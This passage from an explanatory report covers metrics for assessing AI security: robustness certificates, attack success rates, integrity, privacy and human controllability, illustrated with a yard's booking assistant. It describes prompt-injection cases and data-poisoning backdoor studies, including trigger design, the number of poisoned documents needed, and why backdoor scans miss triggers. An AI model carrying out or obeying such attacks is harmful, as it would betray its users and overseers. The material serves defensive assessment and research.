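4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within that radius, at a confidence level that depends on the number of noisy copies.

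In the formula, doubling σ doubles the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but more noise makes the picture harder to classify, which tends to lower pA.

The radius is a distance in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An attacker who spreads a total change of 0.64 evenly can shift each value by 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. Shifting every value by the conventional limit of 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, far outside the radius, so a certificate of 0.64 doesn't rule out attacks at that limit.

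An assessor can turn certificates into a metric by calculating the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with at least the required certified radius. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues warn that such bounds are often much too low. The true value lies between this bound and the accuracy measured in attack testing. Jung and Szyller point out that refuting a certificate takes different evidence from refuting a claim about robust accuracy. One successful attack inside the radius disproves a certificate, but it does not disprove a claim of 80% robust accuracy, which allows for individual failures.

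#### Does a certificate imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the model can certify the wrong answer. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a probability of 0.75. With two classes and σ = 0.5, this classifier gets a certified radius of about 0.34 for every picture, including those it misclassifies.

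Robustness certificates also face practical objections. An attacker can rotate the picture or make some other change that the chosen norm doesn't measure well. Someone who can see the certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples, so only trusted people should have access to the certificates. A user who hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues accept that incomplete protection is better than none, but think that the promise of a guarantee is likely to make people complacent. The best reply to their criticism is that, as they concede, the radius does measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example when the true class is known. An assessor who works with unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures knows the true class, so certified accuracy is sound evidence in an assessment, for attackers who stay within the certified norm and distance.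 A certificate for a live picture at the gate is much weaker evidence, because nobody has checked whether the picture shows a lorry or a disguised van.

This reply doesn't address attackers who use other kinds of change. A panel that covers a tenth of the picture will usually lie far outside a radius of 0.64, so the yard would still have to test panels directly.

### Language models and agents

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because changing one word can reverse an email's meaning, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it. Robustness to accidental disturbances can still be measured much as it is for pictures. Tamponi and colleagues mention changes to characters, words and sentences, such as typing errors, substitutions and differences in style. The yard could give its booking assistant 500 requests, then the same requests with typing errors added, and compare how many bookings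 are correct.

The usual metric for attacks is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on how the assessor runs the test. Suppose the yard adds a chat window where registered hauliers can manage their bookings, and some try to persuade the assistant to give them more slots than the rules allow.

The *attack set* is the collection of attempts used in the test. Suppose 1% of familiar attempts from a public collection succeed against the assistant, and 30% of attempts written specifically for the yard's rules do. A set with 90 familiar attempts and 10 specific ones gives an expected success rate of 3.9%. A set with 50 of each gives 15.5%, although the assistant is the same. Success rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same attack set.

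The number of attempts matters as much here as it does at the gate, so the assessor should state whether the rate is per message or per conversation, and how many messages each conversation allowed.

The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the assistant promises an extra slot but the booking tool rejects it, a grader that reads only the chat will count a success, and one that reads only the booking list won't. Either rule can be reasonable, but the assessor should check how often the grader applies it wrongly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends examining an agent's steps as well as the outcome, because a small early error can lead to serious actions later. For example, the assessor might find in the log that the assistant tried to override the booking limit and failed only because the server was down.

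An attack can also disrupt an agent's work without achieving the attacker's goal. Talluri cites the AgentDojo benchmark, in which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 69% of its tasks without an attack but only 45% under prompt injection. The assessor should therefore measure both the attack success rate and how well the agent does its ordinary work during an attack.

Recent work has found that defences with low reported attack success rates can fail far more often under adaptive testing. In one case that Talluri describes, the attack success rate for a defended language model rose from 2% to 50%. A low rate on a static attack set is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist determined attackers.

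### How a robustness figure can mislead

A fixed test set can hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller created such weak points by giving plausible wrong labels to 1% of the training pictures, favouring those close to the boundary between two classes. After training a model to resist attacks, they tried to restore the correct answers with changes of up to 8/255. This worked for 91.10% of the relabelled pictures that the model had learned to mislabel, while the ordinary attack success rate for the same model was 36.82%. Because the researchers created the weak points themselves, the higher figure doesn't predict how often a real attacker would succeed, but it shows how far some inputs can depart from the average. If most failures at the gate involved tall white vans, for example, a thief who discovered this would use one. The assessor can look for such groups by breaking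 the results down by type of vehicle and adding new pictures wherever failures cluster.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as developers adjust their systems to pass it. Accuracy may keep rising on the pictures and attacks in the test without improving on others. Keeping some test material secret slows this down, and so does replacing part of it for each assessment.

A perturbation limit that is too tight can make the system look safer than it is, because the test leaves out what attackers would really do, while one that is too loose can make it look worse, because some altered pictures no longer show a recognisable vehicle. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* suggests asking whether a motivated attacker would use altered inputs at all. A thief might instead drive in behind a lorry before the gate closes, and no accuracy figure for the classifier would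 reveal that weakness.

Averaging over attack types understates the risk when attackers can choose which type to use. Suppose four types of panel succeed in 1%, 2%, 3% and 30% of attempts. The average is 9%, but a thief who knows which panel works best will succeed 30% of the time. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when testing leading CIFAR-10 models against several types of attack. An average makes sense for weather, provided the assessor weights each condition by how often it occurs, but for attacks the assessor should report the highest success rate for any single type. Even that figure may be too low if attackers can try several types in turn. Two panels that each fool the classifier on a different 10% of approaches would together defeat it on 20%.

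## Measuring integrity and confidentiality

A system that someone has tampered with can still do well in every robustness test, because the tampering may have left a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Most integrity metrics therefore measure how well the developer can account for the system's parts, and only a few measure how the system behaves.

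### What an attacker can alter

An attacker could alter the training text, model weights, retrieval store or configuration of the yard's booking assistant. The configuration includes the assistant's standing instructions and its tools' permissions.

| Part | Metric | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Share of records with a known origin, and the number without one | Whether a known source was honest |
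| Weights | Share of model files whose signature the system checks on loading | Whether the model already had a backdoor when its developer signed it |
| Retrieval store | Share of changes approved by someone with authority | Whether the approver noticed a false rule |
| Configuration | Share of instructions, settings and permissions under hash checks | Whether the approved settings were safe |

A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. A *digital signature* is computed from the hash and a secret key, so someone who swaps the file can't produce a valid signature without the key.

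Suppose the assistant consists of 40 files and checks 38 of them whenever it starts. Coverage is 95%, but this is inadequate if the other two files hold the standing instructions and the tool permissions. A threshold of 100% is realistic here, because the developer can list every file and checking one takes almost no time. The assessor can verify the figure by changing one byte in each file of a test copy and counting how many changes stop the copy from starting. A check made only at download would miss a file that someone replaces on the server a month later.

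A retrieval store changes too often to be checked against one fixed hash, so the developer has to record who made and who approved each change. Even small gaps in this record are dangerous. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. If the yard's store holds 20,000 documents and 99.9% have an approval on record, the remaining 20 could include enough malicious documents to attack four questions.

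The developer has to define "known origin" before counting how much training data has one. A web address isn't enough, because the content behind it can change between listing and download. According to the same survey, an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. Those 40,000 or so images would all come from listed addresses. Recording a hash of the content along with the address lets the developer detect such changes.

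Even an unchanged page can contain text from strangers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. The developer may know who owns such a page without knowing who wrote all of it.

The yard probably bought its model, and the supplier may have published little about the training text. Model provenance is the record that links the finished weights to the base model, data and code of each training stage. The developer should report the share with known provenance separately for each stage and write "unknown" where there is no record. Otherwise, a well-documented set of the yard's own emails could distract from a base model whose history nobody knows.

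### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that larger models are safer from poisoning attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly. The assumption comes from how researchers used to describe these attacks, which was by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Larger models learn from more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to supply more of it.

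The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

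The study compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

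The pattern held in two smaller experiments. In the first, the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the second, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small specialised set) to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

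Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the study, that the main difficulty for attackers is getting any chosen document into a training set, not the number they need.

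Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it is to poison training data through web comments. They multiplied the 3.4% of pages that have comments by the 71.9% chance that a comment survives text extraction and the 5.5% chance that the page then passes the quality filters, which gives about 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which they consider feasible with automated tools. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so placing the same amount of poisoned text would take many more comments.

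#### Later results

Newer experiments have tried more harmful behaviours, and the numbers vary.

| Study | Training stage and model size | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | A hidden tool call | None worked below 750, and success was common from about 1,000 |
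| Hu and colleagues | Initial training, then clean post-training, 0.6 to 4 billion | Running an attacker's script | 250 failed in all five runs. 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts in one run |

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data.

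In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models that they later turned into agents for running computer commands. The trigger was a folder path containing a company's name. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, even after three stages of clean post-training.

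It is unclear how these results extend to the largest models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they trained models to favour one brand over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times its size kept under 15%. The results may differ because the two teams planted different behaviours.

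#### Thresholds in percentages and in counts

The number 250 isn't a safe limit. It applies to one behaviour in one set-up, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on fine-tuning that needed only 100 examples. A threshold set as a percentage can still let in enough poison for an attack. If a developer requires a known origin for 99.9% of a 260-billion-token training set, the other 0.1% is 260 million tokens, more than 600 times the poison in the 2025 study. Any percentage limit has this weakness as a defence against poisoning, including China's 5% limit on harmful content in a data source.

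Fine-tuning sets are small enough to count. If the yard fine-tunes its assistant on 40,000 old emails and knows the origin of 98% of them, 800 are of unknown origin, which is more than the 750 in *SilentCall*. A limit of 50 emails of unknown origin would be stricter, and it wouldn't loosen as the collection grew. The yard also needs a limit on how many emails may come from any single outsider, because a haulier who has sent 1,000 emails is a known source but could still be an attacker.

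### What a clean backdoor scan shows

When testers know the trigger, they can measure a backdoor directly. Souly and colleagues recorded how often the trigger worked, how often the model behaved normally without it, and how often the model ignored a similar-looking string. An assessor usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, so a backdoor scan tries many candidate triggers and looks for suspicious changes in the output. If it finds none, the assessor knows only that those triggers, tried that many times, caused no behaviour the scan can detect.

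A trigger of ten characters drawn from an alphabet of 100 can take 10²⁰ forms, and ordinary use won't reveal it. Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned models 300 everyday command-line requests, and the models never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

In the same experiments, a trigger made of rare punctuation marks worked on only 1.8% of single tries in the largest model, so even a tester who guessed the right string and tried it once would probably have seen nothing. The folder-path trigger worked far more often, but it looks so normal that a search for strange strings would miss it. Results also do not carry over to a retrained model. Three training runs with the same recipe at 1.7 billion parameters gave success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

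Scans do catch backdoors planted by careless attackers. *SilentCall* found that clean training examples keep a backdoor conditional on its trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber them, the behaviour starts to appear without the trigger and is easy to detect. The developer can also test the scan by planting backdoors in copies of the model and reporting how many the scan finds. A clean result from a scan that found 18 of 20 planted backdoors is stronger evidence than one from an untested scan, but only for backdoors similar to those planted.

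For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run, because a hidden command does no harm until the agent executes it. In a test of 10,007 cases, the detector in *SilentCall* caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. If the booking assistant made 2,000 harmless calls a day, the clerk would have to deal with about 35 false alarms, so the yard would also need a threshold for false alarms.

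### Three kinds of leak

Confidentiality needs separate figures for training data, for user and system content, and for the weights, because the information escapes by different routes.

User and system content is whatever the system can reach while it runs, such as customers' files, other people's conversations and its own hidden instructions. The assessor can plant fake records, such as 100 invented price lists, then measure the share of attacks that extract at least one list and count how many different lists are extracted. The count matters because one successful attack could expose a single list or all of them.

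The test has to cover every channel through which data can enter or leave the system. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An assessor who only typed questions into the chat window would have missed it.

An attack success rate is of little use for measuring the risk of weight theft, since a thief may need to succeed only once. More useful metrics are the number of people and programs that can read the files, the share of accesses that are logged, and the time it would take to copy all the weights out. At two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion weights fills 26 gigabytes. If outbound traffic is limited to one gigabyte a day, copying takes 26 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Published security levels for model weights grade such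 protections by the attacker they should stop. An attacker can also build an imitation by querying the model. The metrics for this attack are the number of queries and how closely the imitation's answers match the model's.

### Membership inference

For training data, the standard test is *membership inference*, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer alone can do harm. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis.

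The attacker computes a score for the record and compares it with a cut-off, as *Win-k* (2025) explains. The simplest score is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text and tends to be lower for text from its training data. Moving the cut-off changes both the *true-positive rate* (TPR), which is the share of members that the attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR), which is the share of non-members that it flags.

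Average accuracy is a poor summary of such an attack. Suppose it identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. On those members and 1,000 non-members, it would be right 50.25% of the time, which looks harmless, but ten people have lost their privacy. Testers therefore fix the FPR at a low value and report the TPR at that value. At an FPR of 0.1%, random guessing would flag 0.1% of members, while this attack flags at least 1%.

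Measuring an attack at a low FPR also shows whether its results would be useful to an attacker. Suppose a competitor has a list of 10,000 hauliers and wants to know which 100 of them appear in the yard's training emails. In one test in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the simple loss attack flagged 15.3% of members at an FPR of 10%. At those rates, the competitor would flag about 15 real customers and 990 other hauliers, which would make the list nearly useless. An attack with a TPR of only 10% at an FPR of 0.1% would flag 10 real customers and about 10 others, so about half of the flagged hauliers would be real customers.

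The figure is reliable only if the test includes enough non-members and they resemble the members. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false positive, so the assessor needs many more non-members. If the members are emails from 2024 and the non-members are from 2026, the attack may only be detecting dates. A simple check is to try to separate the two groups by their words alone, without using the model. In the 2026 test, this kind of check flagged 9.7% of members at an FPR of 10%, no better than guessing, which suggests that the groups were similar.

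### Differential privacy

A membership test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, but *differential privacy* mathematically limits how well any membership attack can work. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, which tends to make the model less accurate.

Let M be a randomised procedure, here the training of a model. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

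Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) allows for rare failures and has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's record out of *n* would satisfy the definition with δ just above 1/*n*.

The definition leads directly to limits on membership inference. Let D contain the person's data and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the results that would make the attacker answer "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, so

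TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped and for the results outside S, which gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ. Rearranged, that is

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR)

Both limits apply, so the lower one counts. With an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, they come to:

| ε | e^ε · FPR | 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR) | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.6% | 0.11% |
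| 1 | 0.27% | 63.2% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 86.5% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40.3% | 99.75% | 40.3% |
| 8 | 298% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, no attacker can correctly flag more than 27 members in 10,000, compared with 10 by guessing. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that flags almost all of them. These limits describe the worst case, so such an attack may not exist, but a developer can prove very little from the guarantee alone at this ε.

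#### Choosing ε

The December 2023 draft of SP 800-226, NIST's guidance on evaluating differential privacy guarantees, describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases (NIST, 2023). It notes that many deployments use values between 1 and 20 and that the larger ones don't always provide meaningful privacy, though they may in some situations. The draft sets no maximum and lists the choice of ε as an open question. A developer who cites SP 800-226 in support of a threshold should quote the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

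The values used in practice vary enormously. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, collects the published ones. Some of them appear below, each with the highest TPR it allows at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Deployment | ε | What the guarantee protects | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband data | 0.2 | One user | 0.12% |
| Microsoft, Windows telemetry | 1.672 | One user's data for six hours | 0.53% |
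| Apple, emoji suggestions | 4 | One user's data for a day | 5.5% |
| US Census Bureau, OnTheMap | 8.6 | One person | 99.98% |
| Apple, new-word suggestions | 16 | One user's data for a day | Over 99.99% |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, per analyst and month | Over 99.99% |

Most of these systems publish or collect statistics. The next-word predictors in Google's Gboard keyboard are the closest to a language model, with values from 0.69 to 10.61 depending on the language. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) gives a median ε of 2.7 for commercial organisations, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for the academic literature. At an FPR of 0.1%, those medians allow TPRs of up to about 1.5%, 33% and 0.11% respectively.

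That spread is wide enough that a developer can find a precedent for almost any ε, so precedent alone is a weak justification. OpenDP, which runs a public registry of deployments, says few guidelines exist and the decision often depends on context. A better approach is to start from the harm, decide what TPR would be tolerable at a given FPR, and calculate ε from that. If the yard could accept a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.1%, then e^ε can be at most 10, and ε at most 2.3.

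A value of ε also means little until the developer states what it covers. The NIST draft considers the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε. If the yard protects single emails, a haulier who sent 600 of them has far weaker protection than the number suggests, and the yard should protect each haulier's whole correspondence instead. Repeated use of the same data adds up as well. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 can cost a total of 1, and by the same simple addition, twelve monthly retrainings at ε = 2 can cost 24. (More careful accounting often gives a lower total.)

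The developer has to report δ as well as ε, because a developer could report a lower ε for the same guarantee by choosing a larger δ. Some developers calculate privacy in another form and convert it to ε and δ. In the draft's example, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰.

### What a leakage test and a guarantee each prove

A leakage test proves that the system leaks at least as much as the test found. As in robustness testing, a better attack may reveal more.

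A guarantee proves that no attack can exceed the limit, including attacks not yet invented. It holds even if a thief takes the weights, because it covers everything that anyone could compute from them. But it depends on a correct implementation and the right unit of privacy, and it covers only the training data. It doesn't protect a price list that the assistant reads from a customer's file, nor does it protect against theft of the original emails. It also allows conclusions that don't depend on one person's data, such as that hauliers generally book early on Mondays.

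A test can show that a guarantee is false. Suppose a supplier claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, and the assessor measures a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1% on a large enough sample. Under the claimed guarantee, the TPR could be at most 0.27%. A TPR of 2% requires e^ε to be at least 20, so the true ε is at least 3.0, and the supplier has made an error in the code or the accounting. If the assessor had measured a TPR of 0.2% instead, the result would have been consistent with the claim but would not have confirmed it.

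## Measuring controllability

An assessor can measure robustness, integrity and confidentiality without involving the yard's clerk, but measuring controllability has to include the clerk, because control can fail even when the stop button works perfectly. The clerk may not notice that the booking assistant is confirming slots for a day when the yard is closed, or may notice but hesitate to stop it.

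### From the definition to tests

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the technical specification on controllability, requires that a system be able to show its state to its controller and carry out the controller's instructions. The specification treats these abilities as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, so a system can meet both requirements while nobody is overseeing it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The article sets no threshold for any of these abilities. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or leave some of them to the organisation that uses it. If that organisation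 has to provide trained overseers, the developer should state how much training its controllability figures are based on.

Together, the two texts suggest five abilities to test.

| Ability | Test on the booking assistant | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| See the state | Put the assistant into known states, such as working, waiting or stuck, and ask the clerk which it is in | Share identified correctly, and time taken |
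| Take over | Have the clerk take over half-finished bookings | Share completed, and time until the clerk has control |
| Stop | Press stop at random moments, including when the queue is full | Share of stops that work, longest delay, and actions completed after the press |
| Reverse | Ask the clerk to undo a known set of actions | Share fully undone, and time taken |
| Reach a safe state | Inspect the system after every stop | Share of stops that end in the declared safe state |

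The definitions in TS 8200 make these tests stricter. An uncertain state counts as unsafe, so a stop fails if the assessor can't tell from the log whether the last email was sent. A system is "out of control" when it can't receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because of a lost connection, a defect or a lack of resources. The assessor should therefore also press stop with the network cut and the server overloaded. TS 8200 distinguishes transferring control from using it. If the assistant gives up control of a booking before the clerk has taken over, the transfer has failed even though both followed their instructions.

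### Probabilities and delays

Control succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose the clerk notices a fault with probability 0.9, decides in time with probability 0.8 after noticing it, and the stop command then works with probability 0.99. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 71%. A perfect stop command would raise it only to 72%, while raising the probability of a timely decision to 0.9 would bring it to 80%. A developer who reports only the 99% leaves out the two steps that are more likely to fail.

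The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If the assessor measures decisions in a separate test, where an alarm tells the clerk that something is wrong, the result will probably be too high. A clerk who has to discover the fault unaided will often discover it late and have less time to decide.

Delays are easier to judge when expressed as the number of actions an agent completes before it stops. An agent that takes five actions a second and needs two seconds to stop completes ten more actions after someone presses the stop button. If that person took 30 seconds to notice the fault and 10 to decide, the agent has completed 210 actions since the fault began, and stopping it instantly at the press of the button would have prevented only ten of them.

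The assessor should also count separately how many of those actions were irreversible, because the clerk can restore a cancelled booking but can't unsend an email. Stopping the assistant can also cause damage. If the assistant moves a booking by cancelling the old slot and then reserving a new one, a stop between the two steps leaves a haulier with no slot. The developer can avoid this by combining the two steps into a single operation that either completes or changes nothing.

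### Approval, later review and sampling

Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. Under "human control", the application can't start anything without confirmation. With a "human-in-the-loop", a person takes part in most decisions and can step in at any time. A "human-on-the-loop" mainly supervises and corrects decisions afterwards. With a "human-out-of-the-loop", people decide little more than whether to use the application. The level affects how much harm a reviewer can prevent.

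| Arrangement | Can prevent | Cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A single harmful action, even an irreversible one | Harm that the approver doesn't recognise, or that builds up over many harmless-looking actions |
| Review of every action afterwards | Repetition of an error, and lasting damage from reversible actions | The first occurrence, and damage from irreversible actions |
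| Review of a sample afterwards | A common error going on for long | Most individual errors, including a rare serious one |

The choice between approving actions beforehand and reviewing them afterwards often depends on workload. If the assistant takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval needs 20 seconds, approving everything takes just over 11 hours. Reviewing everything afterwards takes as long, but the hauliers don't have to wait for it.

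A 5% sample takes 33 minutes to review. It is a good way to estimate the error rate, but a poor way to stop a particular error. Suppose 20 of the day's actions are wrong and the clerk recognises 90% of the errors in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is about 60%, so an error that common will probably be discovered within a day or two. If only one action is wrong, but it sends a customer's price list to a competitor, the chance of finding it is 4.5%, and the competitor will already have the list.

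The yard can combine the arrangements by requiring approval only for irreversible or expensive actions. If there are 40 of those a day, approving them takes 13 minutes. But the yard needs a way to identify them. Qi and colleagues describe agents that ask for human confirmation when their confidence drops, but an agent won't ask if it is confidently wrong or is following a hidden instruction in an email. A fixed rule in the email tool, such as "no attachment leaves without approval", doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

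### How closely people check

All three arrangements depend on a person paying attention. But people trust an automated system more when it is accurate, and those who trust it more are less likely to detect its failures. The clerk's 90% may therefore fall as the assistant improves.

Poretschkin and colleagues warn that users who overestimate an application may supervise it too little, so that it runs with more autonomy than its developer intended. For example, if a clerk approves everything an AI assistant proposes, the assistant operates at a level close to "human-out-of-the-loop", even though its documentation still describes "human control".

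An approval rate doesn't show whether a clerk catches an AI assistant's errors. If the clerk approves 1,998 of 2,000 actions, the assistant may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading them. The assessor can find out by planting errors in the queue. If the assessor plants ten a day for 20 working days and the clerk rejects 150 of the 200, the detection rate is 75%. The planted errors should be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, since a clerk who meets one every few minutes will be looking for the next. As with robustness, the assessor also needs a second figure, which is the share of correct actions that the clerk rejects.

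The assessor can measure over-reliance more directly by having the clerk decide some cases before seeing the assistant's proposal. The metric is how often the clerk then replaces a correct answer with the assistant's wrong one.

A second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses. If each reviewer misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1% of false matches. If the second follows the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest, that share rises to 5.5%.

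### The controllability classes of ISO 26262

Car makers have quantified human control for years. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur (*exposure*), and whether the people involved could avoid the harm (*controllability*). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), they assume an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

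| Class | Meaning | Drivers or others usually able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

The controllability class helps to decide how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the parts involved, on a scale from A to D called the automotive safety integrity level. No class is a pass or a fail. In an example from Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an event with medium exposure, possibly fatal injuries and class C2 requires level B, while the same event in class C3 would require level C. The manufacturer may therefore develop parts less rigorously when people can more easily control the event, and the percentage limits when it may do so.

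The tests used to assign controllability classes provide weaker evidence than the classes' percentages require. Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, describe the usual test for C2, in which 20 ordinary drivers face the fault and none may fail. Passing this test supports a controllability of only about 85%, below the 90% in the table. The same paper gives 90% as the most that such studies can realistically prove, so they cannot realistically establish the 99% required for C1.

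Manufacturers can ask experts to rate controllability instead of testing drivers. Galaske et al. examined this approach in a BMW driving simulator, where 19 employees with experience of controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance each rated eight critical situations. The experts tended to rate the situations as more serious, but disagreed among themselves about as much as the novices did. Repeating a situation also affected both groups similarly. The study was small and measured ratings, not reactions, but it gives no support for replacing a test on 20 drivers with the opinions of a few experts. The same objection applies to a yard that wants to skip planted errors because its clerk is experienced.

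### From drivers to AI agents

Parts of this approach suit an AI agent well. The test subjects are ordinary users, the fault is specified in advance, and success means avoiding the harm, a stricter standard than pressing the right button. Rating severity separately also makes sense, because 90% control may be enough for a misplaced booking but not for a leaked price list.

The percentages don't carry over to AI agents because they assume a driver at the wheel who can feel the car pull to one side. Human oversight of agents is increasingly intermittent, as Qi and colleagues point out, and an email that leaks a price list looks like any other email. The number of events matters too. If an agent produces 1,000 hazardous events a year and people control 90% of them, 100 still end in harm. Steering faults also occur regardless of whether the driver is paying attention, whereas an attacker can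 time the hostile email for the clerk's lunch break.

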